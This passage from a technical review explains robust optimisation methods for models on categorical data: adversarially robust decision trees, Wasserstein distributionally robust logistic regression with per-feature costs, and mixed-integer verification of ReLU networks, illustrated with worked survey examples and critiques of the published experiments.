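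$$\sum_f\sum_{s\ge x'_f} b_{1fs}\;+\;\sum_f\sum_{s<x'_f} b_{3fs}\;+\;w_1+w_3+w_6 .$$

The first sum is 1 if the root sends the altered record left, and the second is 1 if node 3 sends it right. Each of the last three terms is 1 if its node on the path predicts "at risk". For the current tree, both sums and all three terms are 0. Another tree can classify this altered record correctly only if it sends the record off this path or predicts "at risk" somewhere along it. The limit is valid for every tree, so the solver can derive it from one candidate and use it to rule out others.

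Each combination of shift and cuts has its own constraint, so the solver starts with only the constraint $T\le n$ and adds violated constraints during a single branch-and-bound search, as described earlier.

A direct version of this is slow. Justin and colleagues speed it up by giving each record its own variable $t_i$ and replacing $T$ with the sum of these variables. They add constraints that set $t_i$ to 0 whenever the tree already misclassifies record $i$ on the original data. This is safe because the opponent gains nothing by changing a record that is already misclassified. On three small artificial datasets, the version without these constraints solved 96 of 384 problems within two hours. The improved version solved the same number within 32 seconds, making it up to 225 times as fast by this measure.

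### The cheapest errors first

The inner problem is easy to solve for a shallow tree. For each record that the tree classifies correctly, the method calculates the smallest change that would move the record to each leaf with a wrong label. The tests on the path to a leaf set a lower limit, an upper limit or both for each feature, and the smallest change gives each feature the permitted value nearest to its original one. If the limits for some feature contradict each other, no record can reach the leaf.

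Suppose eight people answer the questions in the example, a change of one hospital visit costs 2 and a change of one night costs 1:

| Person | Visits | Nights outside | At risk | Cheapest change that causes an error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | yes | one night fewer | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | yes | one night fewer | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | yes | one visit fewer | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | no | two visits more | 4 |
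| 5 | 1 | 2 | no | one visit and one night more | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | yes | none, already wrong | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | no | one night more | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | no | two visits and two nights more | 6 |

The tree classifies seven people correctly. With a budget of 6, the opponent causes the lowest-cost errors first. The errors on persons 1, 2, 7 and 3 cost 5 in total. The next error would cost 3, but only 1 is left, so three people remain correctly classified.

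Sorting is optimal because every error counts the same. The five new errors that need the least budget need 8 in total, so no shift with a budget of 6 can cause five. This argument would fail if some errors counted more than others. Suppose an error about Person 5 counted as 5 and every other error as 1. Sorting would do damage of 4, but using 3 of the budget on Person 5 and the other 3 on Persons 1, 2 and 7 together would do damage of 8. The opponent would then face a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, and would need something like the dynamic programming described earlier.

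For a tree with $L$ leaves and a dataset of $n$ records, the procedure takes on the order of $Ln+n\log n$ steps. The largest dataset in the experiments has about 2,560 training records, and a tree of depth five has up to 32 leaves, so the procedure checks at most about 82,000 record-leaf pairs. The number of steps doesn't depend on how many shifts of the whole dataset are possible, because the records affect one another only when the opponent divides the budget.

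For categorical features, the search for the smallest change covers only one-hot rows with a single 1, which excludes the impossible rows that ROCT's limits would allow. For shifts in a known direction, it covers only increases or only decreases.

In a 2025 conference abstract, Vos, Justin and Vayanos apply the same approach to trees that recommend an action, such as a treatment, instead of predicting a label. Their method finds the worst shift within a given Wasserstein distance in linear time.

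### Why robust trees ask fewer questions

Each question helps separate the labels, but it also gives the opponent another way to send a record to the wrong leaf. The table shows this trade-off for the eight people by comparing the full tree with two smaller ones. One has only the first question and flags everyone with more than one visit. The other has no questions and flags everyone.

| People classified correctly after the worst shift, out of 8 | Both questions | First question only | No question |
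|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Budget 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Budget 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each of the three trees performs best at a different budget. The second question corrects one error on the original data, but it lets a shift cause errors about Persons 1, 2 and 7 using little of the budget. At a budget of 6, even the first question makes the tree worse overall.

Justin and colleagues also penalise each question in the tree by subtracting a small amount from the number of correct predictions. These penalties always add up to less than one correct prediction, so they only break ties in favour of smaller trees.

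### Requiring predictions to stay the same

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, had earlier used mixed-integer optimisation for robust trees, but their aim was to protect training against errors in the recorded features and labels. On the difficult problems with many features among 75 public datasets, their robust trees improved accuracy on held-back data by 1.3% on average.

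According to Justin and colleagues, the earlier method maximises accuracy on the original data but permits only trees whose predictions never change:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i)=y_i\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad f_\theta(x_i+u_i)=f_\theta(x_i)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } u\in\mathcal{U}.$$

A tree that obeys this rule has the same accuracy before and after any permitted shift, so its worst case is easy to calculate. The rule may also be desirable in itself, for instance if an agency wants to promise that no decision depends on how an interviewer words a question. But it excludes trees that would misclassify only a few more records in the worst case, and it even forbids changes in prediction that would correct an error.

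The rule is especially strict with a shared budget, because it must hold for shifts that use the entire budget on one record. In the example with a budget of 3, a shift can change the first-question tree's prediction for any one of Persons 2, 3, 5 and 6, but not for two of them at once. The rule excludes this tree even though it loses at most one person.

Justin and colleagues illustrate the difference with nine records at $x=1,2,\dots,9$. The first four have label 0, the other five have label 1, and each record can move by up to 1. A tree that predicts 1 when $x \ge 6$ makes two errors in the worst case, on the records at 5 and 6. No classifier can do better, because the records at 3 and 5 can both move to 4, and those at 4 and 6 can both move to 5. Each pair has opposite labels, so at least one record in each is misclassified.

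For the stricter rule, Justin and colleagues give a tree that predicts 1 from $x=2$ upwards and count three errors. That tree breaks the rule, because the record at 1 can move to 2. Wherever a tree's prediction changes between 1 and 9, some record is close enough to cross that point, so only a constant prediction satisfies the rule. The best constant prediction is 1, which makes four errors. The comparison is therefore four errors against two instead of three against two, which strengthens their argument.

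### Testing on simulated shifts

The experiments used 12 public datasets with integer or categorical features, including votes in the US Congress, evaluations of cars and positions in chess. The datasets had 47 to 3,196 records, and Justin and colleagues held back a fifth of each for testing. For each feature, they drew the probability $\rho$ that an entry stays the same from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and replaced values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. They used four averages for $\rho$, from 0.6 to 0.9. They set the budget through the parameter $\lambda$, where 1 means no robustness and smaller values mean a larger budget. With maximum depths from two to five, this gave 1,536 instances, or 192 for each value of $\lambda$. The solver had two hours and one processor core per instance, and returned its best tree so far if it ran out of time.

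The baseline was an ordinary optimal tree, trained with the same method and a budget of zero. Its training penalised the number of questions, with the penalty tuned on part of the training data. This makes it a stronger baseline than a greedy tree or an optimal tree that overfits.

For each instance, Justin and colleagues generated 5,000 shifted copies of the test data, changing each entry at random with the same probabilities and geometric distribution that had determined the prices. They recorded the average accuracy over the copies and the lowest accuracy, which they call the worst-case accuracy. They did not search for the most damaging permitted shift, so this figure is not the accuracy under that shift. Shifts drawn this way can also fall outside the perturbation set, as explained earlier.

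Robust trees generally did better on the shifted data. The lowest accuracy rose by up to 12.48 percentage points and the average accuracy by up to 4.85 points. These were the largest gains, so a user should expect smaller ones. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.75 and 0.9 worked best. Smaller budgets gave the trees too little protection, and larger ones made them too conservative.

In that best range, robust trees lost 5 to 10 points of accuracy on average when the test data did not shift. Even with the largest gain in average accuracy under shift, 4.85 points, and the smallest loss without it, 5 points, robust training would raise expected accuracy only if a shift were more likely than not. The case for robust training is stronger if a shift is almost certain, as when an agency has already decided to reword its survey, or if a very bad result would be much more harmful than a slightly worse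 average.

### Smaller trees and unfinished proofs

As the budget grew, the trees shrank and the solver left more proofs unfinished. The second column below shows how many one-step changes the budget would allow per 100 records if every entry had the same $\rho$. The lower number is for $\rho = 0.9$ and the higher is for $\rho = 0.6$.

| $\lambda$ | One-step changes allowed per 100 records | Median number of questions | Instances with a gap above 50%, out of 192 |
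|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30–75 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.75 | 12–31 | 2 | – |
| 0.85 | 7–17 | 2 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 4–11 | 3 | – |
| 0.95 | 2–5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.97 | 1–3 | 4 | – |
| 0.99 | 0–1 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

At $\lambda=0.5$, at least half of the trees had no splits, so they gave every case the same label. D3M Research Group's *Robust Optimal Classification Trees*, the software guide for this method, therefore recommends values between 0.7 and 1 in most settings and advises users to try several.

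The theory predicts small trees, but some of them may be small because the solver ran out of time. A tree without questions is the easiest to find, and a large gap means that a much better tree could exist. With a gap of 50%, for example, a tree that is right about 60 of 100 records in the worst case has an upper bound of 90. At $\lambda=0.5$, more than a third of the instances had gaps above 50%, so the best trees may have more questions than the median of zero suggests.

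Even a little robustness made the problem harder. The solver finished 48 fewer instances at $\lambda=0.95$ than at $\lambda=1$, where there is no adversary. Increasing the budget further, to $\lambda=0.85$ or $0.5$, changed the number of finished instances by no more than seven and mainly widened the gaps on the unfinished ones.

### What the robust trees knew in advance

The robust method had a large advantage over the ordinary tree because only the robust method received the value of $\rho$ for every feature. When the average was 0.9, about 31% of the draws exceeded 1, so those features could never change. The robust method could build its tree on them, while the ordinary method had no information to identify them.

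Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing which answers are reliable, and a simpler method could use the same knowledge, for example by leaving out the least reliable features or training an ordinary tree on randomly shifted copies of the data. Justin and colleagues tested neither approach, and they did not compare their trees with adversarially trained ones or with a greedy robust method such as GROOT. Their experiments are good evidence that preparing for shifts helps, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from exact optimisation.

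Justin and colleagues also tested shifts that differed from the ones they had assumed. In three tests they lowered every $\rho$ by 0.2 or 0.1, or raised it by 0.1. In four others they changed each $\rho$ at random by up to 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. The gains were much the same as before, which is reassuring because experts can only estimate these probabilities.

However, these tests change how often answers shift more than which answers shift. When every $\rho$ is lowered by the same amount, the most reliable features stay the most reliable, so a tree built on them should still do well. A harder test for the robust tree would be a shift in people's answers to a question that the expert considered safe.

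The simulated shifts also moved each entry independently in a random direction, whereas rewording a survey question would probably push many people's answers the same way. The method can represent such one-sided shifts, but the main experiments did not include them. None of the 12 datasets contained real answers from before and after a survey changed.

The test sets were often small as well. Eight of the datasets have fewer than 300 records, which leaves fewer than 60 for testing. In the smallest, a single test record accounts for about ten percentage points of the result. Justin and colleagues also split each dataset only once. The 5,000 shifted copies reduce the noise from the simulated shifts, but they all start from the same few test records, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with a different test set.

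### A direct comparison on two datasets

Justin and colleagues compared their method, which uses a shared budget, with the stricter method of Bertsimas and colleagues, which requires unchanging predictions. They used the two datasets that have only yes-or-no features. On average, Justin's trees had a higher lowest accuracy than the ordinary tree, while Bertsimas's trees had a lower one at every value of $\lambda$. The difference between the two methods reached about 15 points. On unshifted data, Bertsimas's trees were about 40 points less accurate than the ordinary tree, and Justin's were less than 25 points less accurate.

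The stricter method finished about twice as many instances within two hours. Many of these were easy, because the rule left only trees without questions. On the instances neither method finished, the stricter method generally had larger gaps.

The loss of 40 points is suspicious, because it was about the same at every value of $\lambda$. To make the methods comparable, Justin and colleagues converted the shared budget into a limit for each record:

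$$\sum_f |u_{if}|\ \le\ \frac{-\log\lambda}{\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

At $\lambda=0.9$ and $\rho=0.9$, the limit is about 0.05. A change that small cannot move a yes-or-no answer across a threshold halfway between 0 and 1, so the rule should have had almost no effect, leaving the tree close to an ordinary one. Unfinished searches and the lack of any penalty on the number of questions may each account for part of the loss. The nine-record example is therefore better evidence against the stricter rule than this experiment is.

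## How can logistic regression hedge against shifts in categorical data?

Logistic regression gives each person a probability instead of a label, so an agency can use it to rank people by risk. If a record's score is $s(x)=b+\sum_f w_f x_f$, the model gives label $y$ the probability

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y\,s(x)}}.$$

Training minimises the average logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,s(x)$ is the margin. This loss keeps growing as a prediction gets worse, so an opponent with a shared budget may do best by using it on a few records. Causing the errors that use the least budget first, which finds the worst shift for a tree, doesn't work here. The methods in this section let the opponent choose a probability distribution instead of an altered copy of the data, which makes the problem easier.

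### Moving probability instead of records

A training set of $n$ records can be read as a distribution $\hat P$ that gives each record a probability of $1/n$. To turn it into another distribution $Q$, probability has to move from some records to others. If $d(x,x')$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $x'$, the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to do this:

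$$W(Q,\hat P)=\min_{\Pi}\ \sum_{x,x'}\Pi(x,x')\,d(x,x').$$

Here $\Pi(x,x')$ is the amount that moves from $x$ to $x'$, and the amounts must add up to $\hat P$ on one side and $Q$ on the other. (With numerical features, the sum becomes an integral.) The Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every distribution within distance $\epsilon$ of the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation picks the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in such a set:

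$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Unlike an opponent who alters fixed records, one who shifts the distribution can split a record's probability among several versions of it. The at-risk person from the sorting example answers yes, no, yes, no and has a margin of 5. Changing the first three answers lowers the margin to −4 and raises the loss from 0.007 to 4.02. Suppose the dataset contains only this person and the opponent has a budget of one change on average. If the record has to stay whole, the opponent can change only one answer, which raises the loss to 0.31. If its probability can split, the opponent can move a third of it to the version with three changes and leave the rest in place. This still averages one change, but it raises the expected loss to 1.34.

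The split makes sense if the record represents a group of similar people, a third of whom answer very differently after the shift. Either version could be a real person's answers, unlike a record that places someone half in a shelter and half on the street.

Sun and colleagues show that if each record's probability cannot be split, the distributional problem becomes the one with fixed records again. The ball allows splitting, so with the same average budget it is at least as pessimistic. For categorical data the difference shrinks as the dataset grows. The opponent's linear programme has $n+1$ constraints, one for each record's probability and one for the budget, so it has an optimal solution with at most $n+1$ positive amounts. Each of the $n$ records needs at least one of these, so at most one record needs to be split. With three identical copies of the person above and three changes in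 total, the opponent can alter one copy completely, and both approaches give an average loss of 1.34.

A Wasserstein ball can also protect against sampling error, which arises because the training records are only a random sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) note in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* that a well-chosen radius makes the ball contain the true distribution with high confidence. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the true expected loss. A radius chosen for this purpose can shrink as more data arrive, but more answers to the old questions don't reduce the effect of rewording a survey.

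### Numerical features lead to a familiar penalty

Because probability can split, the opponent's problem is linear in the amounts moved, and its dual is exact:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\nu\ge0}\ \Big\{\nu\epsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i)-\nu\,d(x_i,x')\big]\Big\}.$$

The variable $\nu$ is the penalty per unit of budget. In the example, the right value is about 1.337, where the extra loss from three changes equals the penalty for making them. The formula assumes that labels cannot change, which means the transport cost of moving probability from one label to the other is infinite.

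Suppose all features are numerical and moving feature $j$ by one unit costs $\gamma_j$. Such a move raises the logistic loss by at most $|w_j|$, and it comes close to that rate once a record is far on the wrong side. If $|w_j|$ exceeds $\nu\gamma_j$, moving ever further always pays and the inner maximum is infinite. Otherwise no move pays, and the inner maximum is the ordinary loss. The lowest permissible price is therefore $\max_j|w_j|/\gamma_j$, and the whole problem becomes

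$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)\;+\;\epsilon\,\max_j\frac{|w_j|}{\gamma_j}.$$

This is regularised logistic regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. The common lasso method penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the largest one. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that the robust problem has a convex form that can be solved efficiently, with ordinary and regularised logistic regression as special cases. At radius zero the penalty disappears. This agrees with the general result in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) that the worst-case loss at radius zero equals the average loss on the training data. If labels can change at a finite cost, the problem needs only one more constraint per record.

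Applying this method to categories coded as numbers gives poor results. Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, using a single feature that is always −1 or 1 and has a true weight of 1. When they treated the feature as continuous, the worst distribution gave some probability to a value of 15,312. The estimated weights were much too small, and the true weight lay outside the middle 70% of estimates at every sample size they tried. When they treated the feature as categorical, the worst distribution contained only the two real values.

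### One constraint for every combination

If changing categorical feature $f$ costs $\delta_f$, the robust problem is

$$\min_{w,b,\nu,r}\ \nu\epsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \ell_i(z)-\nu\!\!\sum_{f:\,z_f\ne z_{if}}\!\!\delta_f\ \le\ r_i\quad\text{for every record } i \text{ and every combination } z,$$

together with $|w_j|\le\nu\gamma_j$ for each numerical feature. Here $\ell_i(z)$ is the loss on record $i$ if its categorical answers change to $z$. Ten features with four values each have $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 such records needs about a billion constraints.

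Selvi and colleagues penalise changes to every feature equally, so the penalty for a combination depends only on how many answers differ from the original. The sorting method for linear classifiers can then find the worst combination for each number of changes, from zero to ten. This leaves 11 candidates to compare for each record instead of more than a million.

For the at-risk person and a price of 1, the comparison looks like this:

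| Answers changed | Margin | Loss | Loss minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| 2 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −4 | 4.02 | 1.02 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.05 | −0.95 |

The worst case consists of three changes, even though the first change alone carries a penalty larger than its gain. A search that stopped when the next change brought no net gain would miss it.

The ellipsoid method, which repeatedly shrinks a region known to contain the solution, can solve a convex problem in polynomial time if there is a fast way to find violated constraints. Selvi and colleagues use this to prove that robust logistic regression with categorical features can be solved in polynomial time, up to a small error, despite its exponential number of constraints. The proof depends on the shape of the loss, and for arbitrary loss functions the problem is NP-hard, even with a single record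 and no numerical features. Their software uses constraint generation because the ellipsoid method is slow in practice. The number of rounds has no polynomial limit, but in their experiments the running time grew slowly with the number of features.

### Why no penalty on the weights does the same

Selvi and colleagues also prove that, once categorical features are present, no penalty on the weights makes ordinary logistic regression equivalent to the robust problem. For example, with the weights and budget of the running example, the opponent raises the expected loss of the person who answers yes, no, yes, no by 1.34. Another at-risk person answers no, yes, no, yes and has a margin of −3. Only a change to the fourth answer makes this person's prediction worse, and it raises the loss by 0.97. A penalty that depends only on the weights is the same for both people, so it cannot equal both increases.

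With numerical features, the increase in loss is the same for every record, because the opponent can move a tiny amount of probability far enough to reach the steepest part of the loss. Categorical features limit how far a record can move, so the increase depends on where the record starts.

Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, extend both results to a wide range of losses for classification and for predicting numbers. They also prove that it makes no difference whether the opponent is restricted to real categories or may use fractional mixtures of them, provided that the distance to a mixture is defined suitably. A different distance that looks just as reasonable breaks the equivalence. The version with mixtures takes longer to solve, however. They tested the hinge loss, which is zero for confident correct predictions and rises linearly otherwise, on datasets with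 2,500 records and 30 features, about three-quarters of them categorical. Constraint generation took a median of 1.2 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for the version with mixtures.

### What hedging gains without a shift

Selvi and colleagues tested their method on 14 public datasets with only categorical features, using 100 random splits into training and test data. Both came from the same source, so the experiments measure protection against sampling error. On 12 datasets, one of their four variants had or tied for the lowest average error. Reporting the best of four variants favours the method somewhat, but its lead was statistically significant on seven of the datasets.

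Ordinary regularisation often gave most of the improvement. On a dataset of 148 lymph examinations, the error was 21.2% for plain logistic regression, 17.4% with the lasso and 16.7% with the best robust variant. On a dataset about hearing disorders, robustness alone lowered the error only from 14.2% to 14.0%, while the lasso lowered it to 3.1% and the two together lowered it to 2.8%.

Belbasi and colleagues repeated such tests on eight datasets. The robust method's advantage over plain logistic regression tended to be larger when they trained on only half of the data. With the halved data, its error was within one percentage point of regularised logistic regression's on seven of the eight datasets. On the other, a set of heart scans with 22 yes-or-no features, its error was 19.4%, compared with 23.3% for the regularised model.

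### A separate cost for each feature

Equal costs suit sampling error but not a reworded survey, which may affect one answer much more than another. Sun and colleagues therefore set each cost from the probability $\rho$ that the answer stays the same, adapting the hypothesis test that Justin and colleagues use for trees. For a feature with $c$ possible values,

$$\delta=\log\frac{\rho\,(c-1)}{1-\rho}.$$

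Changing a feature with four values costs about 3.3 at $\rho=0.9$ and 1.5 at $\rho=0.6$. For numerical features, an expert chooses a range $u$ and the probability $\rho$ that the entry moves by no more than $u$ in either direction. If shifts follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, the cost per unit of shift is $\gamma=-\log(1-\rho)/u$. The radius is $\epsilon=-\log\lambda$, with the same robustness parameter $\lambda$ as for the trees.

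Sorting fails when costs differ. In the running example, suppose the first answer costs 2 to change and the others cost 1 each. The first answer does the most damage, 4, but the second and third together do 5 for the same cost. Sun and colleagues find the best combination by dynamic programming. If $a_f$ is the greatest damage from changing feature $f$, the greatest damage $D_f(t)$ from the first $f$ features at a total cost of exactly $t$ is

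$$D_f(t)=\max\big\{\,D_{f-1}(t),\ \ a_f+D_{f-1}(t-\delta_f)\,\big\}.$$

The two terms stand for leaving feature $f$ alone and changing it. For the four questions, with damages of 4, 3, 2 and −1, the calculation fills in this table row by row:

| Questions considered | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 | Cost 4 | Cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 4 | – | – | – |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | – | – |
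| 1 to 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | – |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The last row covers all 16 possible answer sheets with six numbers. The computer calculates the loss for each one, subtracts the penalty at the current rate, and keeps the highest result.

### From the table to one convex programme

The table finds the worst combination for a fixed model, so it could serve as the search step in constraint generation. Sun and colleagues tried this, but they also found a way to build the table into training itself. The constraint for record $i$ says that, for every total cost $t$,

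$$\log\big(1+e^{-m_i+D(t)}\big)-\nu t\ \le\ r_i,$$

where $D(t)$ is the entry in the last row and $m_i$ is the margin on the original record. The logarithm surrounds a quantity that itself comes from a maximisation. Rearranging the inequality separates the two:

$$D(t)-\log\big(e^{\,r_i+\nu t}-1\big)\ \le\ m_i .$$

The left side is now the length of a path through a network like the one for the budget of Model A. Each arrow between two rows of the table adds the damage from one decision, and a final arrow from each total cost $t$ adds $-\log(e^{r_i+\nu t}-1)$. The constraints for record $i$ all hold if the longest path is no longer than the margin. The longest-path dual from the section on exact methods turns this condition into one constraint per arrow and one for the margin.

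The damages are linear in the model's weights, and the final lengths are convex in $r_i$ and $\nu$. Training is therefore a single convex programme and does not need to alternate between attacking the model and updating it.

For ten features with four values each and equal costs, each record's network has 231 arrows and so needs 231 such constraints instead of 1,048,576. There are 11 possible totals, as in the sorting method. With ten different costs, there can be up to 1,024 totals, one for each choice of which features to change. Rounding the costs limits this number. If no cost exceeds 3.3, rounding to one decimal place leaves at most 331 totals, and rounding to whole numbers leaves at most 31.

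### Running times

Sun and colleagues timed the methods on 13 public datasets with 132 to 12,960 records and 3 to 62 categorical features. The cutting-plane method in the table is Selvi and colleagues' constraint generation, which requires equal costs. The times are averages for one model, in seconds.

| Dataset | Records | Categorical features | Cutting planes, equal costs | Path method, equal costs | Path method, whole-number costs | Path method, costs to one decimal |
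|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| online-shopper | 12,330 | 3 | 8,395 | 21 | 24 | 33 |
| nursery | 12,960 | 8 | 11,361 | 97 | 225 | 1,594 |
| car | 1,728 | 6 | 207 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| spect | 267 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 142 |
| audiology | 226 | 62 | 826 | 83 | 142 | 5,392 |

With equal costs, the path method was faster than the older method on all 13 datasets. It was 408 times as fast on online-shopper, 1.6 times as fast on spect and about 10 times as fast on the median dataset. The speed-up was largest for datasets with many records and few categorical features, where the networks are small and the older method needs many rounds.

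Some of the speed-up may come from comparing against the algorithm of Selvi and colleagues, which adds at most two constraints per round, however many records there are. The later version by Belbasi and colleagues can add one for every record, and it trained logistic regression on 2,500 simulated records in a median of less than two seconds. Sun and colleagues did not test that version, and the two papers used different data and settings, so it is unclear how much faster the path method would be than Belbasi's version. However, Belbasi's version cannot handle different costs for different features.

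Costs with more decimal places make the networks larger. On audiology, each model took about an hour and a half with costs to one decimal place, compared with less than two and a half minutes with whole numbers. Constraint generation with the dynamic programme took more than 12 hours on the same problem. Sun and colleagues found that rounding to whole numbers kept the accuracy gains, so the extra precision may not be worth the time.

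### Accuracy under simulated shifts

To test accuracy, Sun and colleagues simulated shifts as Justin and colleagues did for trees, with 5,000 altered copies of each test set and nine values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.99. They used two measures suited to models that output probabilities. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. If a model gives 100 people a risk of 30%, about 30 of them should turn out to be at risk. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who is at risk than to a random person who isn't, so random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

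Compared with the equal-cost method, separate costs reduced calibration error by up to 36.19% on average over the 5,000 test sets and by up to 41.70% on the worst of them. They raised the AUC by up to 18.02% on average and 48.37% in the worst case. These are the largest gains in any single setting, and they appear to be percentage-point differences. The new method also outperformed lasso logistic regression over a wide range of budgets, but the budget at $\lambda=0.99$ was too small to help much, and very large budgets made the models too cautious.

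The shifts were simulated, and as in the experiments with trees, only the new method was given information about which features were likely to change. Sun and colleagues also chose the radius for the equal-cost method, and the penalty for the lasso, by cross-validation on unshifted training data. This favoured the new method, because such tuning tends to select models with little protection against a shift. An equal-cost model with a larger radius might have closed part of the gap, so the results don't separate the benefit of individual costs from that of a larger radius. The paper also doesn't report accuracy on unaltered test data, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost there in exchange for robustness.

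The method kept its advantage when the simulated shifts differed moderately from the assumed ones, using the same seven variations as for the trees.

### Attacks and sampling error together

A model may need protection against both an attacker and sampling error. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, combine both protections for numerical features. An attacker who can move each record by up to $\alpha$ also corresponds to a Wasserstein ball, but this ball limits the largest distance any probability moves instead of the average. Training against such attacks alone can cause robust overfitting, in which a model withstands attacks on its training records but does much worse on new ones.

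Their method first replaces the logistic loss with the loss after the worst attack. This only requires subtracting an amount that depends on the weights from every margin, as with Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier. It then minimises the expected value of this loss under the worst distribution in an ordinary Wasserstein ball. The attacked loss is still convex and rises no faster than the original loss, so the problem is about as easy as the one Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solved.

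A large ball makes the model cautious, but a second dataset, such as synthetic data or records from another region, can help shrink the ball. If the true distribution lies within a known distance of each dataset, it must lie where the two balls overlap. Finding the best model for the overlap is NP-hard even with one record in each dataset, so Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues solve a convex approximation. It has constraints for every pair of records from the two datasets, which makes it the slowest of the methods they tested.

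They trained on 15% of the records in each of ten public datasets and attacked the test records with changes of length 0.05. Training against attacks alone did slightly worse than ordinary logistic regression on three datasets. Adding a Wasserstein ball lowered the error under attack on all ten, for example from 21.5% to 11.8% on audiology. Using the overlap of two balls lowered it further, to 9.0% on audiology. However, the data for the second ball came from a generator fitted to another 45% of the records, so this method benefited indirectly from additional data three times the size of the training set. The attacks were also unrealistic for some of the datasets. All 22 features of spect are yes-or-no answers, and on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.05 is too small to flip any of them.

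## What can be proved about neural networks, tree ensembles and graph models?

For linear classifiers and small trees, a solver can train the model for the worst case and prove that no other model of the same kind does better. Verifying a trained model means either proving that no permitted alteration of a record changes the prediction or finding one that does. Exact robust training is harder because the solver also has to search over all possible models. Solvers can now verify some networks with millions of parameters, but exact robust training remains limited to very small networks.

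### Turning a ReLU unit into inequalities

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function $\max(t,0)$. The sums are already linear, so only the maximum needs special treatment. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unit a yes-or-no variable $a$. If the unit's input $t$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output $y$ is exactly $\max(t,0)$ when

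$$y\ge t,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le t-l(1-a),\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $a=0$, the inequalities $y\ge0$ and $y\le ua$ imply $y=0$. If $a=1$, the inequalities $y\ge t$ and $y\le t$ imply $y=t$.

For example, suppose a unit has $t=3x_1-2x_2+x_3$, where each $x$ is an answer coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Across the eight possible sets of answers, $t$ ranges from −2 to 4. For the answers no, yes, yes, $t$ is −1. Setting $a=1$ would then require both $y\le-1$ and $y\ge0$, which is impossible, so the solver must set $a=0$, which gives the correct output of 0.

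Limits on discrete alterations are linear too. If an attacker can change at most one of those three answers, the solver adds the condition

$$x_1+(1-x_2)+(1-x_3)\le1,\qquad x_1,x_2,x_3\in\{0,1\}.$$

For a category, the entries of the one-hot row must be whole numbers that add up to 1. The solver then looks for the smallest margin that any permitted record can have. If that margin is positive, the original record is certified, and if it is negative, the solution is a successful attack. Tjeng and colleagues released their verifier as MIPVerify, which Marro and Lombardi used to measure their exact distances. It was built for images and treats pixel values as continuous, so rounding could undo its attacks in the tests of Bu and colleagues.

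### Why loose bounds make the solver slow

Branch-and-bound starts by letting $a$ take fractional values. The largest output that the inequalities then permit is

$$y_{\max}=\frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}.$$

For the answers no, yes, yes, this is 2/3, although the true output is 0. If the solver had only the bounds −10 and 10 for $t$, the largest permitted output would be 4.5. Many such errors add up in later layers, so the relaxed network can seem to fail badly when the real one doesn't. The solver then has to split the problem repeatedly to rule out these false failures.

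Tight bounds can remove the yes-or-no variable. If a person answers yes, no, yes and can change one answer, $t$ stays between 1 and 4. The unit is then always active, so the solver can write $y=t$. Other units are always inactive and output 0.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a network with 4,804 ReLU units that reads handwritten digits. Every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking an image took 3.5 seconds on average. When they calculated the bounds for all possible images instead of only those close to the one being checked, the average rose to 58 seconds, and the number of subproblems rose from about 2 to 650. The 58 seconds excludes a one-off calculation of about an hour. When they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric bound, each image took 77 minutes, mostly because the bounds for later layers became much harder to compute.

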